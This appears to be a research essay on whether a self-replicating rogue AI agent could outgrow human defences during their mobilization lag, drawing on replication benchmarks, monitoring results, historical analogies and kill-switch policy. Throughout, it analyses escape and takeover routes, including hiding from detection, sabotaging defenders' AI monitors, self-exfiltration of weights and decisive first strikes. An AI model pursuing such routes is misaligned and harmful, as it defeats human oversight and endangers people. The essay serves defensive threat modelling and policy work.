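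Copying between well-connected data centres takes minutes at most, so hardware is the tighter limit. Most of the machines that Slammer infected could not have run even the small model at a useful speed. AI chips are expensive, so a copy that occupies one all day is likely to displace somebody's work, and owners tend to monitor how their chips are used. The agent could run on more machines by using a smaller model, but that model would usually be less capable.

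An agent could spread almost as fast as a conventional worm if it kept its model on a few powerful machines and used ordinary computers only as tools. But its capacity to think would grow more slowly, and defenders who found those few machines could disable the whole network.

### METR's estimate from 2024

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an influential early analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024. It found no decisive barrier to a population of rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. METR thought such agents might take hundreds of millions of dollars a year through email fraud against businesses, one of their possible sources of income.

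If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $200 million a year would rent about 11,400 of them year-round. A criminal enterprise with that much income would be enormous, but its GPUs would provide only about 0.03 percent of the AI compute likely to be running at the end of 2026. Income from fraud is also limited, because there are only so many victims and banks tighten their checks as losses rise.

METR's researchers disagreed about how much the scenario mattered. Some later gave it less weight because it was unclear how much rogue agents would add to the harm that people could do with similar models.

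### Replication in the laboratory

When the UK AI Security Institute ran RepliBench on seven leading models in 2025, none could do everything that replication requires. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This scoring is generous, because an agent on the real Internet might give itself away in a failed attempt. Every model failed a simple identity check of the kind that banks use, though the institute expected rapid improvement.

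The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that on 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

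Those tests measured each ability separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence by telling each agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The table gives results for four models that anyone can download, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy | Captured servers converted into copies |
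|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 57% |

For all four, breaking into servers was easier than using them. Even the best wasted more than 40% of the servers it captured, so an estimate based on hacking success alone would overstate how fast a rogue agent could grow.

The gap may not last. In the same experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy in 6 percent of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16 percent and Opus 4.6 in 81 percent. These models were released within nine months of each other, and developers have released stronger ones since. But the Claude models were copying Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. A rogue version of a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the company guarding them.

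Air and colleagues also let one small model continue on its own. It made three successive copies on machines in three countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy kept trying at that pace, a third of attempts succeeded and nobody removed any copies, the population would double in a little over two hours. If 6 percent succeeded, as in the third step of another chain they tested, doubling would take about 11 hours.

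These doubling times were measured in a laboratory where the next target was always available. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences, and the machines in the chain already had suitable chips. On the real Internet, an agent might spend days searching for such a machine, and the search would take up most of its doubling time.

A low success rate alone would not stop a rogue agent from spreading. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, run by a model on a single chip, that its developers released into an isolated test network. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked. If nobody removes the copies, a failed attack only delays their spread.

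*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, is more sceptical. It rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting, and finds a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. It compares two studies from 2025, including the RepliBench paper. Air and colleagues' chain of copies narrows the gap, but their agents did not have to earn money or evade anyone looking for them.

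In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. They thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or training. Their review was light and relied on Anthropic's own report.

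METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much fuller access, likewise found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Limited capability offers less protection with each stronger model, so a growth estimate from mid-2026 could soon be out of date.

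### A copied model as valuable property

The estimates so far assume that the agent starts with almost nothing. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) argue that this assumption may be wrong, because an escaped model has a copy of its own weights, which are worth a great deal.

One analogy for a rogue agent is an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The fund is 10,000 times richer, so if the employee's wealth doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take about 13 years. But if the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, that knowledge might be worth closer to 10 percent of the fund than 0.01 percent. At 10 percent, catching up would take only 3.3 doublings instead of about 13.

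Their AI example is a model that a company spent $1 trillion to train, far more than any developer has yet spent on one. The argument has four steps:

1. A monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the training cost, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion.
2. A competitor that buys the weights ends the monopoly, and this halves the total profit.
3. The competitor expects to win 10 to 50 percent of the market.
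4. The weights are therefore worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to the competitor.

The upper figure appears too high, since half of half of $3 trillion is $750 billion. A commenter raised a more serious objection to the second step. Two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production, which would destroy far more than half the profit. Xu replied that this cost is very low for software and that he did not know how such markets work out in practice.

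Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks some governments might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts they are worth much while free models are only a few months behind. The UK AI Security Institute put that lag at four to eight months in 2025. Stolen weights would be worth much more if the escaped model were years ahead of any free model.

The agent would have trouble selling its own weights. A buyer would want to test the model before paying, but a buyer who already had the full weights would no longer need to pay. The agent could not sue, and the buyer could resell the model or report the agent. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that laws against pirated software and distrust of a rogue AI would also reduce the price. Advertising itself for sale could also lead defenders to detect the agent within a day. It might do better to keep its weights and sell its work, although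 it would then need chips to run on.

If the defender in the earlier worked example owned $1 trillion, the agent would start with $1 million. Selling its weights for even a modest $100 million would cut the number of doublings it needs from 13.3 to 6.6 and raise the critical doubling time from 2.0 weeks to 3.9 weeks. The agent would still have to convert the money into something useful.

### A range of doubling times

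The three doubling times below are illustrations rather than forecasts. The last column applies them to the same worked example.

| Growth | Doubling time | Assumptions | Time to match the mobilized defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 months | copies earn about 15 percent more than they cost, or the agent holds back to stay hidden, or it has to recruit people and wait for new hardware | 6.6 years |
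| Middle | 4 weeks | copies earn twice what they cost, by work or fraud; the agent passes identity checks or has human helpers; sellers keep renting it chips | 53 weeks |
| Fast | 1 day | the model fits on a few chips; the agent keeps finding poorly defended machines that have them; defenders remove almost nothing | 13 days |

Daily doubling is the rate least likely to last. Suppose about 40 million H100-equivalents are running. The agent in the example starts with a millionth of them, or 40, and the mobilized defence has 1 percent, or 400,000. To match the defence, the agent would have to take over more compute than Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre, contains, without the owners of that compute stopping it. But it could plausibly go from 40 to 4,000 in its first week by breaking into neglected machines, and then have to rent the rest. If it doubled every four weeks after that, it would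 match the defence in about 27 and a half weeks, ten days after a 26-week mobilization lag had ended. Doubling every four weeks from the start would take 53 weeks.

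## Judging whether an agent could win during the delay

In the last example, the agent broke into neglected machines, rented the rest of its chips, and matched the mobilized defence ten days after the 26-week lag ended. If it had delayed the defenders' work by eleven days, it could have reached that level before they finished mobilizing, without growing any faster. It might not even have needed to match them if it could do something irreversible within those 26 weeks.

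An agent can therefore exploit the delay in three ways:

- outgrow the mobilized defence
- commit one decisive act, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, after which the defender's latent resources no longer matter
- disrupt the mobilization itself, which lengthens the lag

In the worked example, the agent needs 13.3 doublings to outgrow the defence. For a decisive act, it needs only enough doublings to obtain the means, which may be none. Disruption that lengthens the lag helps the agent because the critical doubling time is proportional to the lag. An agent that doubles every four weeks needs 53 weeks to match the defence, so it loses if the lag is 26 weeks but wins if it can extend the lag to a little over a year.

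### France in 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice 43 days later. France and Britain together had a larger economy than Germany, and their empires added much more. The two allies planned for a long war, in which a naval blockade would weaken Germany while their own factories caught up. Germany defeated France before that plan could work.

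The German plan was risky. Most of the German tanks drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that French commanders considered a poor route for a large armoured force. French airmen reported long columns of vehicles there, but their commanders did not believe they were the main attack. The tanks crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, which cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium.

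Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is probably the best-known case of a country winning before richer enemies had fully mobilized, but it is a poor comparison for a small agent. Germany had been rearming for seven years and attacked with about as many soldiers as its opponents had at the front. The Allies had more tanks and guns. France had also called up its reserves eight months earlier, so bad planning contributed at least as much to its defeat as slow mobilization. Germany had built up most of its strength before the war, and other governments saw this and did not stop it. A rogue agent would have to build up its own strength without anyone noticing or intervening.

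Germany's victory also removed only one opponent. Britain kept fighting, and in 1945 its coalition with the Soviet Union and the United States defeated Germany. Similarly, an agent that disabled one government or company would still face the others.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders faced an American economy more than five times the size of their own, and they knew that time favoured the United States. In July 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent, and many of the new ships would be ready in 1943. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned his prime minister that he could do very well for six months or a year but had no confidence in the second and third years of a war.

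Yamamoto was right. On 7 December 1941 his aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships at Pearl Harbor, and within six months Japan had conquered Malaya, the Philippines, Burma and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. In June 1942 Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway. By the end of the war, the United States had put 17 large carriers of one new class into service.

Japan's first strike was not decisive. The American carriers were at sea, the harbour's repair yards and fuel tanks survived, and six of the eight battleships returned to service. Japan also could not disrupt the mobilization, because it could not reach American factories. Its conquests did not strengthen it quickly enough either. It captured a great deal of oil, but American submarines sank many of the tankers carrying it home.

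Japan's leaders had hoped that Americans would accept a negotiated peace rather than fight their way across the Pacific. But the attack on Pearl Harbor motivated Americans to fight, and Congress declared war the next day with one vote against. An agent that attacked before it was able to win might similarly shorten the defender's decision time from months to a day, so it would usually do better to stay hidden.

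France and the United States differed mainly in what they still had after the first defeat. Germany occupied Paris and most of French industry, so France had little left to mobilize, while Japan left American industry untouched. To win, an AI agent's first strike would have to deprive the whole world of most of its latent resources, as Germany deprived France, or do harm so severe that mobilizing them afterwards would not help.

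### Attacks on the mobilization itself

Attempts to disrupt war production in the Second World War had mixed results. In August and October 1943, American bombers raided the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany because nearly every vehicle and aircraft needed bearings. German manufacturers drew on stocks, moved machinery elsewhere and redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings. After the war, American investigators found no evidence that the raids had measurably reduced essential war production.

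Raids on Germany's synthetic fuel plants did far more damage. They began in May 1944, and by September the plants' monthly output of aviation fuel had fallen from about 175,000 tons to about 5,000. Fuel had no good substitute, and the bombers returned whenever repair crews got a plant running again.

An agent would presumably look for something as hard to replace as the fuel plants. It might tamper with the AI models that defenders use, or lock out the few people who can authorise a response. It could also plant false evidence that a rival government was responsible, which could keep officials arguing for weeks. These attacks need few resources, so an agent could attempt them long before it came close to matching the defenders. But sabotage may reveal the agent to defenders who had not noticed it.

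### Knorr on nuclear war

Nuclear war is the clearest case in which the richer side has no time to mobilize. Knorr explained in *Military Power Potential* that nuclear weapons can devastate the interior of any country within days or even hours, and that no known defence could reliably stop them all. The first waves of an attack would be decisive, and would also destroy or disorganize most of the factories and institutions a country would need to mobilize.

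Knorr concluded that the main aim of defence in this situation is deterrence, which requires fully mobilizing forces before war breaks out. Latent resources still mattered in long conflicts without nuclear weapons, such as the Korean War, in which the United States had to mobilize some of its unused capacity.

Growth rates may be irrelevant if an agent could obtain a weapon as destructive as a nuclear arsenal. Even a defender with a thousand times the agent's wealth would need protection already in place. Deterrence would probably work less well than it does between states, because a small rogue agent has no cities to lose and may have hidden copies that nobody could threaten.

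Few acts are that destructive, though. The Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes and disrupted banks and airlines, but they recovered. Whether an agent could commit a decisive act depends less on its doubling time than on its skills, its access to weapons or laboratories, and existing protections.

### Historical lags in the formula

If the agent does have to outgrow the defence, the historical lags indicate roughly how fast it would have to grow. The table uses the 13.3 doublings from the worked example, and its last three columns use the slow, middle and fast growth rates estimated earlier.

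| Source of the lag | Lag | Critical doubling time | Agent doubling every 6 months | Every 4 weeks | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American arms production from June 1940 | about 3 years | 12 weeks | too slow | in time | in time |
| First public COVID-19 vaccinations | 11 months | 3.6 weeks | too slow | about 5 weeks too late | in time |
| A company clearing its own systems (hypothetical) | 3 days | 5 hours | too slow | too slow | too slow |

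A critical doubling time of 12 weeks would be hard for an honest business to achieve. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of Anthropic's revenue at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 16 weeks. An agent that grew at this rate would need four years to match the mobilized defence, so it would lose even if the defender took three years to mobilize. This comparison understates the agent's potential growth a little, because small businesses can grow faster than large ones and an agent that steals does not need to find customers.

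An agent that doubled its resources every four weeks would overtake a defence with a three-year lag, but it would have to sustain that growth for a year, a ten-thousandfold increase. Defenders could stop the growth by removing about 16 percent of the agent's resources each week. They can revoke passwords without building new factories, so it is hard to imagine them removing almost nothing for a whole year unless they did not know the agent existed. A lag of years would therefore more plausibly come from a long detection time than from a long conversion time.

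With the 11-month lag, the contest is closer. The agent that doubles every four weeks loses by only about five weeks, which is well within the uncertainty of these estimates. An agent that doubles daily wins by this calculation, but it would probably run out of badly defended machines before it won.

If the lag is three days, only an agent that spread like a computer worm could win. An agent that doubled in a little over two hours, the fastest rate calculated from Air and colleagues' laboratory results, would match the defence in a little over a day. It would need about six days at the slowest rate, which is a doubling in about 11 hours. Growth on the real Internet would probably be much slower than either.

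An agent that starts tiny could thus outgrow the defence, but only if several things go wrong for the defender. An agent inside a leading AI company might start with much more. If it secretly controlled what ran on a quarter of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, it would already match the mobilized defence in the example without having to double. But the company could switch off those chips as soon as it understood the problem, so the agent's chances would depend mostly on how long it could avoid detection.

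### Could the defenders copy the agent's strategy?

Defenders might grow in the same way as the agent instead of waiting for the lag to end. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good as it is at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 percent of the total. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, credits this argument to his colleague Jessica Taylor.

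The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain it similar influence. That influence has to be flexible, because people do not yet know what they will want to do with it. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it. For example, if a rogue AI makes money by trading, people with a loyal AI can make the same trades and keep the profit.

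Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment, where people can build capable AI but cannot make it pursue their aims. Several of the others involve decisive acts:

- An AI could threaten to release a plague, which would not harm the AI itself.
- A group with 1 percent of resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority would gain nothing by making the same threat.
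- An AI that did not care whether the world survived could take risks that more cautious groups would avoid.

He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. He added that a large majority does not have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad.

Critics answer that a small rogue agent would probably choose a hidden first strike, which the majority could not copy in time. Humans could respond in kind by destroying the agent with overwhelming force, but only after learning that it exists. One reply is that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, not that people wait and imitate what they see. This is a fair reading of Christiano, but it does not answer the practical objection, because people cannot use a strategy before they know they need it.

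Defenders lose more of their advantage the later they start copying. Suppose the mobilized defence is 10,000 times as large as an agent that doubles every week, and defenders start growing at the same rate after five weeks. The agent will have grown 32-fold, so the defence will be only about 310 times as large, and the ratio will stay there. If the defenders wait a little more than 13 weeks, the agent will be as large as the defence.

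Copying may also require skills that people lack. In the comments on the essay, Christiano argued that a loyal AI would gather whatever resources its rivals found useful. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied with an analogy to chess. Someone playing a superhuman program may see that it is gaining better positions, but can match it only by letting another program choose every move. Defenders would need to trust their own AI a great deal before letting it choose their moves, and might not have time to establish that trust during an emergency.

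Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when the majority is already using trustworthy AI to compete, a situation similar to Drexler's prepared world. If most of the 99 groups are busy with other things, the agent faces only those that have mobilized.

### Would everyone else stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that many takeover scenarios give the attacker new powers but leave everyone else as they are. He criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, misaligned AI systems gain the trust of governments, cover much of the planet with factories, and kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

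Buterin notes that in the same scenario, scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in buildings. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. He does not expect humans to win such a war cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

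The formula can include a growing defence. If the agent doubles every *T* weeks and the mobilized defence doubles every *S* weeks, the agent draws level after

log₂(*mD*/*a*) / (1/*T* − 1/*S*).

With *T* = 4 and no growth in the defence, the agent draws level after 53 weeks, as before. If the defence doubles every eight weeks, the agent takes about 106 weeks. If both double every four weeks, the agent never draws level. Scenarios that hold the defence constant can therefore make the agent look much more dangerous than it is.

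Buterin's defences would need three conditions to work, all of which would keep the agent from disrupting the mobilization. The agent must not control all of the world's police and other physical security, it must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not have so much influence over public debate that nobody wants to build defences.

Kokotajlo reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and added his objections. One reader commented that AI would develop the defensive technology too, and that in the scenario all the best systems belong to the same hostile coalition, so they could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI's economic effects, replied that people might catch a system that held back. For example, a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences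 and investigate if the AI had missed a good one.

Kokotajlo doubted that this would expose much. He compared it with public pressure on OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list ten good ways to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but even if OpenAI were pursuing none of them, people would disagree about whether this was sinister. Employees who suspected their AI of sabotage might have the same trouble convincing their colleagues.

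They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo thought a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. Davidson answered that if an AI needed years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, a defender six months behind should be fine. They disagree partly because they have in mind different ways of exploiting the delay. Six months is a small part of a slow industrial build-up, but it could be ample time for a hidden first strike or sabotage.

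Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, objected that defences rarely arrive before they are needed. He noted that some users had developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots, and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. He was describing a failure to mobilize. Buterin is right that defenders in such a world would have powerful tools, but they would also have to use them in time.

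### When a lead gets larger

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger one. He described the worst case as a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies the leader's computing power by a hundred, because the leader can use the added power to find further improvements before anyone else.

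A lead of a given number of months is a larger advantage when capabilities double faster. If capabilities double every *T* months and one developer is *g* months behind another, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*g*/*T*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It measures capability by the length of task a model can complete half the time, which doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models. By this measure, closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the gap remained 4.4 months but the doubling time halved, the tasks would be about three times as long. With a doubling time of 1.1 months, they would be 16 times as long.

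Progress at one leading company appears to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

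Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If so, Anthropic knows things that its competitors do not, and such knowledge can widen a lead.

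Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of the overall pace implies about a tenfold increase in researchers' work. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

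If this speed-up produces better models, which then speed up research more, growth would be faster than exponential. It is too early to tell whether that is happening. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated since 2023, but the best fit was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a faster steady trend. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. With a faster steady trend, the same gap in months would mean a larger lead, but the lead would grow further only if the gap widened.

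So far, the published gap shows no clear sign of growing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. Epoch AI's average for the gap has risen only slightly, from three months in an earlier analysis to four months since January 2026. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up on this measure in about eleven months.

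Other measures are less reassuring for defenders. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity skills, which an agent would need to break into computers and defenders would need to keep it out. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have prepared their models for the public ones, deliberately or not.

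Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the acceleration is much easier to see once the data include Anthropic's internal models. If a private model went rogue, the relevant gap would be the one between it and the best model available to defenders, and that gap could be considerably longer than 93 days.

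Accelerating research would help an escaped agent less than it would help an agent inside a leading company. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on research work and computing power for experiments. An agent with one ten-thousandth of a company's experimental computing power would make progress at one hundredth of the company's pace, even if it could do as much research work. An agent that stayed inside could use the company's chips, data and discoveries. The agent's developer would have the best chance of matching it with an equally capable model, but would first have to work out whether it could trust that model.

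## Shortening the delay, and what that costs

A developer that suspects one of its own models has gone rogue can lose days working out who has the authority to shut it down and what else would stop working. It can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists three capacities the US government needs for managing AI risks: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response (CNAS 2025). These roughly match detection, decision and conversion. Saving a week means giving up far more in some of the three than in others.

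### Noticing an agent sooner

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI now has programs read the written reasoning of every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or tests. This monitoring takes computing power that the company could otherwise use for research or customers.

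Wider monitoring still misses attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports Anthropic's test of its monitoring for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It missed 20 of them every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 in only some trials, so an average trial caught between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks. Both monitors and the agents they watch have probably improved since then.

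Making a monitor more sensitive can catch more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would face 100 false alarms a day, and checking them at half an hour each would take 50 hours. If a real incident happened once a month, staff would see about 3,000 false alarms for each real one, and tired staff might dismiss the real one.

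Reporting duties shorten the time between one organisation discovering an incident and others being able to act on it. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes repeated delays to the implementing rule, and in late September Poireault (2026) reported that key details remained uncertain.

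OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach after recording it. A 72-hour limit would have cut that delay by 26 days, long enough for an agent that doubled weekly to grow thirteenfold. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

Hurried reports contain more mistakes, and someone has to read them. The Australian notice sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours. FBI director Kash Patel said in December that the bureau wanted simpler reporting, so that news of intrusions reaches people who can respond at once (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

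### What the US agencies ask developers to do

Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. NIST is the government's standards institute, and the NSA is its electronic intelligence agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI in general.

The guidance deals with "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. Cases where an agent follows a hacker's instructions do not count. An incident need not affect anyone outside the company, so the definition would probably have covered the secret message board at OpenAI weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The definition also covers actions outside computing, such as unauthorised payments.

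| Stage | What the ten practices ask for | Part of the lag they could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | technical controls; staff who are ready to respond | all three |
| Detect | monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors | detection |
| Respond | collecting evidence; shutting down undesired activity | decision and conversion |
| Recover | verifying containment before agents resume work | none, but it helps prevent a second incident |
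| Report | telling affected parties, the government and the public | detection and decision elsewhere |

The more specific advice is that developers should give agents only the access they need, pay special attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and build ways to stop an agent's activity quickly. They should write down how they will respond to defined scenarios, enforce those responses automatically, and run drills. They should also expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently.

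The advice on recovery addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it rebuilt its damaged service and agents regained internet access the same day.

All of these practices are voluntary. NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, but it is written mainly for those that train or test highly capable agents. It would have done little to help Services Australia, which was a victim, and somebody who modifies a downloaded model at home may never read it.

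*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that federal guidance warns developers against relying solely on AI to restrain other AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that leading companies rely almost solely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to review. More human checks would make a shared fault in the AI monitors less dangerous, but they would also slow detection.

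The guidance also recommends involving executives more closely in pausing and restarting projects, once they understand the risks. This makes good sense for restarting, but having to brief an executive before every pause would lengthen the decision time that the other practices shorten.

### Deciding in advance

OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove even the 30 minutes its staff now have to rule out a false alarm.

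How much that would gain depends on how fast the agent acts. In half an hour, an agent that doubles weekly grows by 0.2 percent, and one that doubles every two hours grows by 19 percent. Half an hour is more than 200 doubling times for a worm as fast as Slammer, which would run out of targets long before anyone responded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, so responding within half an hour of an early alert would have been quick enough. Automatic shutdown is therefore most useful when an agent spreads very fast or nobody answers the alert.

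Responding automatically also makes false alarms more harmful, because no person checks them first. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 percent, and they did so four times in March 2020. China introduced a tighter version in January 2016, which paused trading at 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On its fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and regulators abandoned the system. A shutdown rule for AI could go wrong in a similar way if an agent learned to trigger it and used it to switch off the defender's own systems.

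Axios notes that an agent running on many machines can't be stopped by unplugging one of them. Some tools instead cut off what the agent needs. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's login credentials. In 2024 CNAS proposed building a lock into AI chips so that they would run only with a valid operating licence. Countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge chip had the lock.

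The House is considering a bill that would create a legal power of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let federal officials require companies to disable models that the officials judge capable of catastrophic harm. The power could save days of argument about who has authority, but an order to a company would not reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

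The main drawback of such powers is that whoever holds them could misuse them. An official who can disable a dangerous model can also disable one that belongs to a political opponent, and a government that licenses chips could threaten to shut down another country's hospitals and banks. Anyone who stole the licensing keys, possibly the rogue agent itself, could do the same. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring two separate bodies to agree, which would add hours of delay, or by making each order expire within days unless a court renews it, which would barely delay the initial response.

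Even a justified shutdown would hurt bystanders. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that one could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. This planning would limit the damage and also shorten decision time, because officials can give the order more easily if, for example, a hospital can keep working on paper for two days.

Rehearsals are cheaper than most of these measures. The players in RAND's exercise did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, which officials can work out before a crisis. After a series of technology failures in November 2026, a trade group for infrastructure operators urged chief executives to rank their most important assets and test their response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

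Rehearsals also show officials where nobody is in charge. More than 400 people attended a May meeting on AI incidents, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

### How much standing capacity is worth one week

A defender can shorten the lag or keep more capacity ready, and the earlier formula gives the exchange rate between them. The time an agent needs to match the mobilized defence is *T* × log₂(*mD*/*a*). Multiplying the mobilized share *m* by some factor *f* adds *T* × log₂(*f*) to that time. For this to equal one week,

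*f* = 2^(1/*T*),

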